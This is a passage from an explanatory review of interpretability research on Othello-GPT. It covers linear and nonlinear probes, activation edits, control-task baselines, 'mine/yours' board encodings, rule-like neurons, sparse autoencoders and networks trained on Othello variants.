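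The edits worked best when they started around the middle of the network. The early layers don't yet represent the board reliably, so edits there do damage. If the edits start only in the last layers, the probes' reading changes, but too few layers remain for the network to compute new moves from the edited board.

The opening described earlier shows what a successful edit should do. Black has played E3, which turned E4 black, and White can answer with D3, F3 or F5. Suppose the researchers edit E4 back to white:

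| | D4 | D5 | E3 | E4 | E5 | White's legal moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual board | black | white | black | black | black | D3, F3, F5 |
| Edited board | black | white | black | white | black | D3, F5, C4, E6, E2 |

D3 and F5 remain legal because they enclose D4 and E5, respectively, against the white disc on D5. F3 is no longer legal because the disc it enclosed, E4, is now white. With E4 white, C4 becomes legal because it encloses D4, E6 because it encloses E5, and E2 because it encloses E3. If the network relies on the representation that the probes read, the edit should lower the probability of F3 and raise the probabilities of C4, E6 and E2. The input is still just "E3", after which F3 is legal and the other three are not.

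To score an edit, Li and colleagues count the legal moves on the edited board, five in this case, and take that many of the network's most probable squares. They then add the number of illegal squares on this list (false positives) to the number of legal squares missing from it (false negatives). A perfect edit scores 0. Each illegal square on the list adds 2 to the score because it takes the place of a legal one. If the edit had no effect, the list would start with D3, F3 and F5 and end with two squares to which the network gives very low probabilities. If those two were also illegal, the list would contain three illegal squares and lack three legal ones, for a score of 6.

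The researchers ran this test on 1,000 edits of ordinary positions. When they left the activations unchanged, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors per edited board. Editing the activations reduced the average to 0.12. Another version of the paper counts every square whose probability exceeds a threshold as a prediction, instead of taking a fixed number of squares. With that method, errors fell from 2.23 to 0.22, so the result doesn't depend much on how predictions are scored.

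Nanda is wary of gradient descent because it is powerful enough to push activations far from anything that occurs in normal use. He still considers the result very strong evidence, since the later layers, not the edits, turned the edited board into the right moves. Li and colleagues also made edits with the linear probes, and these left the predictions worse than no edit at all, so pushing the activations towards some probe's target is not enough to produce the effect.

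Later researchers have adopted the test. *MetaOthello* (2026), a study of networks trained on variants of the game, counts errors in the same way but uses a simpler edit, which adds a fixed multiple of a probe's weights to the activations at all eight layers. *MetaOthello* notes that editing every layer may change more than necessary.

### Boards that no game can reach

Someone could accept these results and still doubt that the network represents a board. It might encode only the sequence of moves, which the probes have learned to translate into a board. Editing the activations would then replace one sequence's code with another's, and the network would predict whatever usually follows the second sequence.

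Li and colleagues designed another 1,000 edits to test this possibility. Each produces a board that no legal sequence of moves can reach, such as one with two separate groups of discs. In a real game, every new disc must touch an opposing disc that it encloses, so all the discs form one connected group. Because no sequence leads to these boards, the edit can't work by substituting the network's code for a different sequence, and no training game shows what comes next. The network could only get the moves right if its later layers respond to the arrangement of discs. The average error on these boards fell from 2.59 to 0.06, slightly better than for ordinary positions. This is the strongest evidence in the paper because it separates the board from the history of moves, which go together in any real game.

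The ordinary edits, which flip one disc on a real board, can also produce boards that no game could reach, as *When Generative Models Act as Simulators* (2026) points out. For example, the edit of E4 leaves two white discs after a single move, but Black's first move always flips a disc and leaves White with only one. In the 2026 study's own edits in standard Othello, each editing method did about equally well on reachable and unreachable boards.

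The study also found that this doesn't hold for every game. In a variant where discs never change colour after they are placed, one of the methods could swap the colours of two discs if a game could reach the resulting board. If no game could reach it, the probabilities of the affected squares still moved in the right direction, but the rest of the prediction became much worse. A network trained on a board game therefore doesn't automatically handle impossible boards, so the success in standard Othello is evidence about what that network learned.

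*Large language models learn to represent the world* raises another objection, which its author says he can't refute. In most positions, knowing which moves are legal may be enough to work out most of the board. Perhaps the probes reconstruct the board from a list of legal moves in the activations. An edit would then change the list directly, so a change in the network's predictions would be unsurprising. Using unreachable boards doesn't answer this objection, because they have lists of legal moves too.

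The paper contains some evidence that the probes did not rely on a list of legal moves. If they had, they should do best in the last layer, just before the network turns its activations into probabilities for each move, but their error rises there from 1.7% to 4.6%. Edits confined to the last layers should also work well, and they don't. The list also contains too little information to determine the board late in a game. When 20 squares are empty, there are at most 2²⁰ possible lists, about a million, but 2⁴⁴ ways to colour the 44 discs. Many of those colourings are impossible or very unlikely, so this comparison overstates the gap, but it is hard to see how the probes could identify the colour of nearly every disc from the list alone.

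In the previous section's terms, the interventions show that Othello-GPT represents the current state and uses it to choose a move. They don't show that it has learned a transition function, because each test ends after one prediction. Nobody checked whether the network would keep track of the edited disc and flip it correctly several moves later. The tests also don't show whether the network uses the whole board or applies many local rules to parts of it, since either could produce the right moves after an edit.

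Philosophers have made a similar distinction. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts the interventions as evidence that the model represents the board and uses that representation to make predictions. But it argues that calling this a "world model" does not by itself justify Ng's inference from world models to some degree of understanding.

### Which discs a prediction depends on

Li and colleagues also used the edits to find out why the network predicts a particular move. Suppose it gives D6 a high probability as Black's opening move. They flip the disc on D4 in the activations, run the rest of the computation, and record how far the probability of D6 falls. They repeat this for every disc and colour the board by the results, producing what they call a latent saliency map. Ordinary saliency maps show which parts of the input affected a prediction, whereas this one shows which discs on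 the board affected it, even though the network received only a list of moves.

For the network trained on random games, the discs with high scores are almost always those that make the move legal, meaning the enclosed discs and the one at the far end of the line. Li suggests that someone who had never heard of Othello could perhaps work out the rules from enough of these maps. For the network trained on championship games, many other discs matter too, as one would expect if it had learned something about strategy, since whether a move is good depends on much more of the board than whether it is legal.

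A disc can get a low score on the maps even if the network uses it, because the maps are made by changing one disc at a time. If a move encloses two discs in a row, flipping the one farther from the new disc leaves the move legal, because the nearer disc is still enclosed. The farther disc then gets a low score even though the move would flip it. Similarly, if a move encloses discs in two directions, flipping a disc in one direction doesn't make the move illegal, so the maps can't show that the network would respond if both lines were broken.

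## Is the board in the network, or does the probe compute it?

A probe's accuracy could reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the network has. This is a serious possibility in Othello, because any activations that preserve the list of moves also determine the colour of every disc, even if the network never computes it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that, with enough training data, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from activations that keep all the information in the input. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that the two-layer probes in the first Othello-GPT experiment computed the board and the network did not.

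To find out whether the probe computes the board rather than reading it from the network, researchers measure how accurately a probe can recover the board without the trained network's activations. They need interventions to answer the separate question of whether the network uses the information the probe reads.

### Testing the probe instead of the network

Hewitt and Liang worked with part-of-speech tagging. Their probes had to give each word in a sentence one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For comparison they invented a control task with the same words and the same tags but meaningless answers. They assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it occurred. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them during its own training. Hewitt and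 Liang define

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Two-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two-layer, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are about equally accurate. But the large two-layer probe learned random tags nearly as well as real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Measuring selectivity can also change conclusions about the network. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps a probe that memorises.

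Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, criticise control tasks because the random tags don't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best possible probe just memorises each word's tag. The method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74.48% on a control task, less than 20 points below its score on real tags. This made it look like the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. *Probing via Prompting* questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe.

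Pimentel and colleagues also argue that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information the activations hold. That may be right, but it doesn't help with Othello, because a bare record of the moves holds all the information about the board and would score as well as the board itself. The relevant quantity is how much work the probe still has to do. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure something closer to this, namely the length of the code needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. The code is longer if the probe must be complex to get the labels right.

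It is unclear what control task would suit Othello. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, notes that Hewitt and Liang's design suits properties of single words and is hard to extend to whole sentences. The board depends on the whole list of moves, so an equivalent control would give each list random labels. Long lists rarely recur, so a probe couldn't apply the labels it had memorised to new lists, and every probe would fail. A useful control has to target a shortcut that the probe could take. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes a model's activations at successive points in a chain of reasoning. Because success depends partly on how far along the chain a point is, the study trains its control probes on random labels that they can learn only by recognising the position.

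Li and colleagues used an untrained network as their control. Their two-layer probes did hardly better than linear probes on this network, so two-layer probes evidently can't compute the board from just any trace of the moves. But a trained network might keep a much better organized record of the moves than an untrained one, and a two-layer probe might be able to compute more of the board from it.

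### Whose disc it is

Nanda and colleagues gave the most direct reply by showing that a linear probe is enough if it uses different labels. Their labels recorded whether each disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it was black or white.

In the opening "E3, D3", the disc on D4 is black after Black's move and white after White's. It is "yours" both times, because it belongs to the opponent of the player about to move. The disc on D5 stays white throughout, but changes from "mine" to "yours". A disc's label changes on each turn unless the disc is flipped. These labels suit a network that has to predict moves for both sides, though they seem awkward to a person looking at a board. The same rule applies to both players, since a move is legal if it encloses "yours" between "mine" and "mine".

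If the network stores "mine" and "yours", the colour of a disc depends on two things at once:

| Disc | Player to move | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| mine | Black | black |
| mine | White | white |
| yours | Black | white |
| yours | White | black |

No weighted sum can reproduce the last column. Let *m* be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A linear probe computes *am* + *bt* + *c* and should answer "black" when the result is positive and "white" when it is negative. The two rows with black discs require

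*a* + *b* + *c* > 0 and −*a* − *b* + *c* > 0

Adding these gives *c* > 0. The two rows with white discs require

*a* − *b* + *c* < 0 and −*a* + *b* + *c* < 0

Adding these gives *c* < 0, which contradicts the first result. The colour corresponds to the product of *m* and *t*, and a linear probe can't multiply two activations. A two-layer probe can produce the right answer.

The accuracies fit this explanation. In Nanda and colleagues' tests, linear probes for black and white reached about 75%. Identifying every occupied square and guessing its colour would give about 73.5%, so these probes had learned almost nothing about colour. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6% at the best layer, slightly above the 98.7% that two-layer probes reached for black and white.

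The objection was therefore probably right that the two-layer probes of 2022 computed something themselves. They had to combine each disc's owner (the current player or the opponent) with whose turn it was. But this is trivial compared with working out which discs have flipped over dozens of moves, and the linear probes show that the network had already done that.

Nanda and colleagues found signs of the same encoding in the network's attention heads and weights. Some attention heads attend only to every other move, and so only to one player's moves. The researchers also compared the probe for empty squares with the network's weights. When someone plays A4, attention heads in the first layer add a vector to the residual stream that records the move. If the probe's "empty" direction reflects something the network computes, this vector should point the opposite way. The average cosine similarity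 between the two over the 60 playable squares was −0.862, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. This agreement would be hard to explain if the probe had computed for itself which squares were empty.

Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, restricted the probe further. Ordinary linear probes have a separate direction for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares, 192 in all. They instead trained one vector for each square and three state vectors shared by all squares, together with a linear map that turns the activations into a small table. The score for "E4 is mine" comes from multiplying that table by the vector for E4 and the vector for "mine". This probe has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the ordinary probes, and still reaches 99% accuracy. It can't fit each square independently,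 which makes it less likely that the probes' accuracy comes from their own flexibility.

### Two baselines that disagree

How impressive 99.6% is depends on how accurate a probe is on an untrained network, and the two Othello papers report very different figures for this. Li and colleagues report error rates for linear probes that correspond to accuracies between 71% and 73%, while Nanda and colleagues report accuracies between 34% and 37%.

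The second set of figures can't be a fair measure of what a probe can recover from a random network. Nanda and colleagues also give a baseline that uses no network and always guesses the most common state of each square at each point in the game. It is right 61.8% of the time, and a properly trained probe should find at least the regularities it relies on.

The change of labels doesn't explain the gap either. Guessing whose discs are on the occupied squares gives about 73.5% accuracy under both labellings, close to the figures from 2022. Nanda and colleagues don't discuss the low numbers, which are near the one third expected from guessing among three equally common answers, so the probes may not have trained properly or the scoring may have been different.

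The 2022 figures are the better baseline. Measured against them, training Othello-GPT improved the linear black/white probes by only a few points, whereas a 35% baseline would make the gain look large. The "mine" and "yours" probes score far above both baselines, so the main result holds.

### A board on which nothing flips

An untrained network still isn't the toughest comparison, because it mixes up the record of moves. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, asks instead how much of the board someone could predict from simple facts about the moves, without ever working out a flip. Garg, an independent researcher, proposes that every probe score needs two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a predictor can reach from a stated set of simple facts about the input. The ceiling is the accuracy it could reach with the full input. The difference between them is the headroom, and a probe's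 normalised score is the share of the headroom that it recovers:

*U* = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A score of 0 means that the probe does no better than the simple facts, and 1 means that it does as well as anything could. In Othello the ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. Garg computed three floors, each of which adds facts to the one before:

| Facts available to the predictor | Floor, black/white | Floor, mine/yours |
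|---|---|---|
| Number of the move and location of the square | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Also whether the square was among the last four moves, who played it, and its distance from the last move | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Also whether anyone has ever played there, who did, and how long ago | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The facts in the last row describe the board as it would look if discs never flipped. This description is correct for about 80% of all squares, mostly because it identifies the empty ones, but for only about 65% of occupied squares.

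Garg then trained new probes on the original Othello-GPT, using 1,000 random games. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached an accuracy of 0.986, which the paper rounds to 0.99. With the highest floor this gives

*U* = (0.986 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) = 0.176 / 0.19 ≈ 0.93

Garg reports 92%, and the small difference comes from rounding the floor. So the probe recovers nearly all of the board state that depends on flips. The linear black/white probe scores 0.745, which is far above the 0.46 that Garg gives for chance but below the floor of 0.80. Its score is therefore no evidence that the network tracks flips.

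The nonlinear black/white probe recovers only 45% of the headroom, but Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions and describes the results as lower bounds for that reason. In the 2022 experiment, the best two-layer probes of Li and colleagues were 98.3% accurate, which is a little over 90% of the headroom by the same formula. The comparison is rough because the test games were different, but it suggests that the 45% figure is mainly due to the small training set.

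The method can weaken other claims much more. Earlier researchers had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat, a chatbot from Meta, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg found that a simple classifier reached 92% to 98% from the wording of the conversations alone. The probes have almost no headroom over that classifier, so their scores can't show whether the chatbot represents its users.

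Garg's floor for Othello has a weakness, however. As the paper describes them, the facts concern one square at a time and leave out the neighbouring discs, which cause flips. Garg acknowledges that a predictor with approximate rules for flips would do better, which would raise the floor and lower *U*. A flexible probe with the whole record of moves might do better still.

This is much less of a problem for a linear probe. White's move to D3 flips a black disc on D4 only if there is a white disc farther along the line, for example on D5. A linear probe on a record of the moves computes a weighted sum, in which D3 has the same effect on D4 every time, so it can only approximate this rule. In Garg's comparison, a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 0.808 with only the simple facts and 0.989 when the network's activations were added. The network must have computed the flips, because nothing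 else comes between the list of moves and the activations.

### Present but unused

None of this shows that the network uses the board to choose a move, a gap that Belinkov calls a main limitation of probing. In one study that Belinkov reviews, researchers trained networks on data in which a property had the same value in every example, so the property was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to read it from the networks' activations.

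Interventions on language models had given mixed results before Othello-GPT. Belinkov cites two such studies. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe to adjust a model's representation of whether a subject was singular or plural, and the model became better at choosing the matching verb form. Elazar and colleagues removed properties such as parts of speech from a model's activations and found that removing a property did not always do much harm, even when probes could read it very well. A successful probe therefore doesn't guarantee a successful edit, and each case needs its own test.

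The edits of Li and colleagues already provided such a test for Othello-GPT. Nanda and colleagues replaced their gradient descent with a single addition at each layer:

*x*′ ← *x* + α*v*

Here *x* is the activation vector for the latest move, *v* is the direction that the linear probe associates with the desired state of a square, and α sets the strength of the edit. To turn a disc on E4 from "yours" into "mine", they add the vector for "E4 is mine". They scored 1,000 edits in the same way as Li and colleagues:

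| Edit | Errors with no edit | Errors with gradient descent | Errors with vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.723 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This result is convincing because the method is so simple. The vector for a square depends only on the layer and the desired state, not on the game, so it can't contain the right moves for a particular position. The network's later computations have to combine the vector with information about the other discs to find those moves. Erasing a disc is an especially demanding test because the input usually still lists the move that put it there, yet the network predicts moves as if the square were empty.

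Lee and colleagues then changed several squares at once by adding several vectors, and the errors stayed near zero. One would expect this if each disc has its own direction that the network reads independently.

### What an edit can't settle

Like Li and colleagues, Nanda and colleagues had to edit several layers before the predictions changed properly. They suggest that information from before the edit may remain, and that the network may also repair its own computation after a disturbance, as researchers have seen in other language models. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that editing a single layer does have some effect, and that editing only the latest move's vector was an engineering choice. A different technique might achieve the same result with one layer. So far, the successful edits show what happens when researchers impose a new board at several successive layers, which is not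 quite how the network normally arrives at one.

Lee and colleagues tried edit strengths from 0.25 to 2.5 for every test case, in all combinations when they edited several squares. This shows that some strength works in nearly every case, but a single fixed strength might do worse. They also tested only boards that passed their check for legality, so their results provide no evidence about impossible boards.

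An edit can also work with a direction that differs somewhat from the one the network uses. *MetaOthello* describes networks that learned more than one version of the game, with separate probes for each version. Vectors from the probe for one version steered the network's predictions in another nearly as well as the correct vectors did, even where the two sets of vectors were only moderately similar. So a successful edit shows that the vector overlaps enough with something the network uses, but doesn't prove that the probe has found the exact form in which the network stores the board.

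The network might also contain several copies of the board, only some of which the probe reads. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested this by training linear probes after one of the middle layers, where they scored 99.4%. It then removed the directions these probes used from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes scored 33%, which the paper describes as no better than random and takes as proof that the board has only one linear representation. But always answering "empty" would score higher than 33%, a problem the untrained baseline of 2023 also had. Even if the 33% is right, it only rules out a second linear copy at that layer.

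Othello-GPT's activations already contain the flips in a form that a weighted sum can read, so the probe does not compute the board. The original two-layer probes only had to add whose turn it was. The network also uses this information, at least for its next move. Whether it always relies on the whole board is still unknown.

A failed probe also doesn't prove that a network lacks a simple representation of the board. The linear probes of 2022 failed because researchers had looked for black and white, and for a while this looked like evidence that the network had no such representation. Nanda and colleagues warn against projecting human preconceptions onto a network. If a network calculates gravity and one of its activations equals the square of the distance between two objects, someone looking for the distance would call the representation nonlinear, although the formula needs the square.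 In Othello, researchers knew the complete state and only had to find the right labels. Nobody can write down the complete state for a network trained on ordinary text, and Belinkov notes that probes are mainly useful to people who already have an idea of which properties to look for. A failed probe on such a network may mean only that the researchers looked for the wrong property.

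## Does Othello-GPT choose moves from one board or from many local rules?

After each move, a program that follows Othello on a diagram flips the enclosed discs and then applies the definition of a legal move to every empty square. Probes and edits show that Othello-GPT has something like the diagram, but they don't show how it does either step. Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined individual parts of the network and concluded that it probably has no general procedure for either step. Their best guess is that it adds up many separate rules, each concerned with a few squares. They called this an interim report and said they couldn't rule out that the network also contains a more compact algorithm.

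Most of the rules they describe are in Othello-GPT's neurons. The small network inside each layer has 2,048 neurons. Each one computes a weighted sum of the residual stream and converts it into a number that stays near zero unless the sum is high enough. The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the residual stream. It can therefore work as a rule that adds a particular piece of information whenever the stream contains a particular combination of information.

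### From the moves to the board

Working out which squares are occupied is easy, because a square stays occupied once someone has played there. The first layer's attention heads pass each move on to the vectors for later moves. Nanda and colleagues' probe separated empty from occupied squares with 76.8% accuracy just before this step and 98.9% just after it. *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a working note behind the report by Lin and colleagues, describes the same mechanism.

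The colours are harder to track, because a disc can flip many times. The heads that read only one player's moves can supply information about who placed each disc, but not about whether it has flipped since. Using a probe, Nanda and colleagues found that the network also encodes which discs the latest move has flipped. Most squares don't flip on any given move, so a probe that never marked a flip would still have high accuracy. They therefore scored the probe by F1, which reaches 100% only if the probe marks every flipped disc and no others. The F1 score rises from 75% in the first layer to 97% in the sixth. When they subtracted the "flipped" vector for one such disc, the network's predictions moved towards those for a board on which that disc had not flipped. The average number of errors fell from 1.686 to 0.486, a less complete effect than that of editing the disc's owner directly.

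Othello-GPT can't track a whole game the way a person with a board would, by applying each move's flips to the previous position. It processes all the moves in parallel, and each layer can use information about earlier moves only from the layers before it. If the board after move 20 is complete only in the sixth layer, the seventh layer can compute the board after move 21, and the eighth, which is the last, can compute the board after move 22. Updating the board this way for a full game would take about as many layers as there are moves.

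A comment under the post by Lin and colleagues points out that whatever the network takes from earlier moves must therefore be a partly computed board, which is probably but not certainly right. This fits the finding in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) that the attention layers copy the colour of each disc from earlier moves, though Maar calls this description a rough approximation.

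Lin and colleagues traced one rule that corrects such a partial board. It concerns A4, on the top edge, and the three squares below it. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron in the second layer pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". Suppose White played A4 to capture black discs on B4 and C4, with a white disc on D4 closing the line. All three discs are now white and it is Black's turn, so "yours" is correct for each.

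The neuron responds to whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not to who owns them, so it is sometimes wrong. For example, if White plays A4 to capture discs along row A while column 4 holds only black discs, nothing in the column flips, but the neuron still pushes the three squares towards "yours". Lin and colleagues report that the network takes more layers to reach the right state in such cases, but other parts of it eventually correct the error. They also found that the rule doesn't carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

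This rule is a heuristic in the ordinary sense, but it is the only rule for updating colours that they explain in detail. The working note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, says it is natural to suppose that the network combines many similar rules, but leaves verification for later. Lin and colleagues add that the probes' readings for many squares rise and fall repeatedly through the early layers, as one would expect if imperfect rules were adding up. Other kinds of gradual computation might produce the same pattern, so nobody knows how many such rules the network uses to compute the colours, or how much of the computation depends on them.

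### From the board to a move

The evidence about how the network chooses moves is much better. *Othello GPT 1* (2025) gives the simple example of a neuron that is strongly active when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opponent's disc and F4 holds a disc of the player to move. Playing F2 would then enclose the disc on F3, and the neuron's output raises the probability of that move.

Lin and colleagues call such an arrangement a board pattern and count 1,036 of them. They looked for neurons that were active exactly when the board contained one of a group of patterns that all made the same move legal. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons did this with an F1 score above 99%. Neurons above this threshold in the fifth, sixth and seventh layers covered 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the threshold to 90% and including neurons from every layer raised the share to 90.6%.

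The figure 1,036 is the number of ways to combine a square, a direction and a number of enclosed discs so that the whole line fits on the board, with 672 along rows and columns and 364 along diagonals. (A few of these start on the four central squares, where nobody plays.) A complete set of detectors would therefore be the definition of a legal move, written out line by line. "Heuristic" is a misleading name for this part of the network because a perfect pattern detector would never be wrong about the line it covers, unlike the rule about A4, which is a guess. The rule for legal moves in Othello is itself local, since one valid line is enough to make a move legal.

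Such detectors would also work on the impossible boards that Li and colleagues created with their edits, because each line on those boards looks like lines that occur in games. The success of the edits is therefore not evidence that the later layers respond to the board as a whole.

Other neurons are closer to rules of thumb. Lin and colleagues found some "clock neurons" that respond mainly to how many moves have been played. The move count helps predict legal moves, because corners and edges are rarely legal early in a game, but it doesn't specify where the discs are.

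Switching off a single pattern neuron in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by an average of only 1.5%, compared with a change of 0.03% for other squares. In the last layer, doing so raised the probability by 15%, so the neurons there lower the probability of legal moves, possibly because training on random games rewards giving every legal move the same probability. The small effect in the middle layers could mean that several neurons do the same job, or that pattern neurons matter less than their accuracy suggests.

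*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extended the search to every neuron, fitting a decision tree to each one using 6,000 games. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions, in this case at most four, about the owner of a square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in the sixth layer (45%), the tree fitted well, explaining more than 70% of the variation in the neuron's activity. Replacing well-fitted neurons throughout whole layers with the outputs of their trees left the network's predictions nearly intact, while removing the same neurons damaged them badly. This is stronger evidence than the single-neuron test because it shows that the simple descriptions capture most of what those neurons contribute.

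The same study ran a more specific test. For each playable square, it chose two patterns that could each make a move there legal. It then switched off all the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern, and compared positions containing only that pattern with positions containing only the other.

| Effect on the move's probability | All 60 squares, targeted pattern | All 60 squares, other pattern | 48 outer squares, targeted pattern | 48 outer squares, other pattern |
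|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The study's abstract reports an effect 5 to 10 times stronger for the targeted pattern, but that holds only for the strictest measures on the outer squares, which the study singled out after squares near the centre gave poor results. The average fall is about twice as large for the targeted pattern. Even on the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability in nearly two thirds of cases with every neuron the method identified switched off. The study reports that it is missing some mechanisms. This may be partly because a four-level tree can't fully describe a long line, since enclosing four discs involves six squares.

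Late in the game, Othello-GPT seems to use at least one unidentified mechanism that finds legal moves without relying on the board. Nanda and colleagues used their probes to find the first layer at which all 64 squares were right. They also converted the residual stream after each layer directly into move probabilities, to find the first layer at which the most probable moves were all legal. From about move 30, the moves were often legal at an earlier layer than the board was right, and this became more common towards the end. The trend was the same when they required only 90% of the board to be right, or only the squares that make the moves legal.

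Othello-GPT still uses its internal board late in the game. When Nanda and colleagues edited discs on that board after move 30, the average error was 0.112, compared with 1.988 when they left the activations alone. A shortcut is also plausible at this stage, because most of the few empty squares are legal moves. The network might do well by combining "this square is empty" with simple facts about the square's neighbours. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for choosing moves, or that its early layers produce a quick initial prediction and later layers use the board to refine it.

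### Neurons may be the wrong units

Counting rule-like neurons makes sense only if the network stores its rules in single neurons. Maar tested a natural theory of how neurons compute flips, in which each rule covers one direction and a fixed number of discs that have to flip before the line reaches a disc of the player who just moved. The theory was false, which Maar takes as mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. This evidence applies only to flips, because the pattern detectors belong to a different step.

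A sparse autoencoder offers another way to divide up the computation. It is a second network, trained to rebuild the activations by adding up a small number of vectors, called features, from a large learned set. Researchers don't specify what the features should stand for, so the autoencoder might reveal units they wouldn't have thought to look for.

In *Research report: Sparse autoencoders find only 9/180 board state features in OthelloGPT*, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features to look for the states of individual squares. Linear probes could identify 180 of the 192 possible square states well. Only 9 of the autoencoder's features identified a square state well, and all 9 only separated empty squares from occupied ones. After readers suggested changes, such as training on earlier layers, the number rose to 33.

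The network in this experiment, which Huben and colleagues trained themselves on 640,000 games, was weak. It predicted illegal moves 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% for the original. But another group reported very similar results with the original network, so poor training is unlikely to be the main explanation.

The probes found the board in the same activations, so this result does not mean that it is missing. Training rewards a sparse autoencoder for using few features at a time. If several neighbouring discs often have the same owner, the autoencoder may therefore use one feature for the whole run instead of one for each disc. Commenters on the report raised this possibility, and one of them had found that features in later layers tended to represent combinations of nearby squares, which would fit with detectors for lines.

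*Evaluating sparse autoencoders with board game models* proposed testing whether the board can be reconstructed from a sparse autoencoder's features taken together. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning* (2024) found features that detect interpretable properties of Othello and chess boards. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reports that features in early layers capture fixed attributes such as the edges of the board, while those in deeper layers reflect changes to the discs.

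The most detailed attempt so far is Zhang's master's thesis, *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2026), which uses a 6 by 6 board. Zhang replaced the small network in each layer with a sparse version and fitted decision trees to its features. The replacements hardly changed which moves the model chose. The trees predicted when a feature was active with an F1 score above 99% for 58.1% of features in the first layer, but for only 1.8% in the sixth.

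Zhang's trend conflicts with the neuron study, which found its clearest rules in the sixth and seventh of eight layers. The two networks differ in size, and Zhang scored predictions of whether a feature is on, while the neuron study scored predictions of how active a neuron is. Zhang also compared single trees with large collections of trees and attributed 13% to 20% of the features to concepts missing from the thesis's list of game properties. A low share of "explained" units can therefore reflect gaps in the researchers' list of properties as well as a lack of rules in the network.

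### One list of moves, two boards

If the network stores its rules separately for each situation, training it on two games might produce two collections of rules. *MetaOthello* tested this with networks of the same design, each trained on 40 million games, half from standard Othello and half from a variant. In one variant, NoMidFlip, a move flips only the outermost two discs of an enclosed line. If Black encloses three white discs in a row, all three turn black in standard Othello, but the middle one stays white in NoMidFlip, so the same moves produce different boards.

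The cross-game edits described earlier showed that the network uses much the same vectors for the board in both games. *MetaOthello* also found that the small network in the fourth layer adds information distinguishing the two games, almost exclusively on the squares where they differ. One attention head in the fifth layer then passes this information to later computation.

Editing this circuit changed which game's moves the model favoured. The study used move lists that are valid in both games and measured the probability the model gave to next moves that are legal in only one. Without an edit, 48% of that probability went to standard Othello moves. Pushing the circuit towards the standard game raised the share to 68%, and pushing it the other way cut it to 1%. The same edits to the next most important head in the layer had no effect.

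In a related test, the study added a vector for "this is NoMidFlip" in the fifth layer. More of the network's predictions then followed NoMidFlip, but probes read the NoMidFlip board about as accurately as before. Both games define a legal move the same way, so their legal moves differ only because their boards do. The simplest explanation is that the network holds both candidate states for the disputed squares and the circuit selects which to use. That is hard to describe without distinguishing a board from the process that reads it.

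But the network doesn't always keep both boards. In another variant, DelFlank, captured discs disappear and players may move next to any disc of their own. *MetaOthello* estimates that of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be valid in standard Othello at move 10. On longer lists of moves that are valid in both games, probes read the standard board with 99% accuracy and the DelFlank board with 67%. The network apparently keeps a second board only if doing so helped during training.

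A last experiment kept the rules but shuffled which token stood for which square in half of the games. The vectors for the two versions of the board looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03. A single rotation raised it to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random vectors after the same treatment. Rotating the activations mid-computation also made the network predict correct moves under the other naming scheme. Whatever rules the network has learned, they have the same structure under both naming schemes. All of these networks had eight layers and an even mixture of two games, so the results may not hold for uneven mixtures or larger models.

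### When a move breaks the rules

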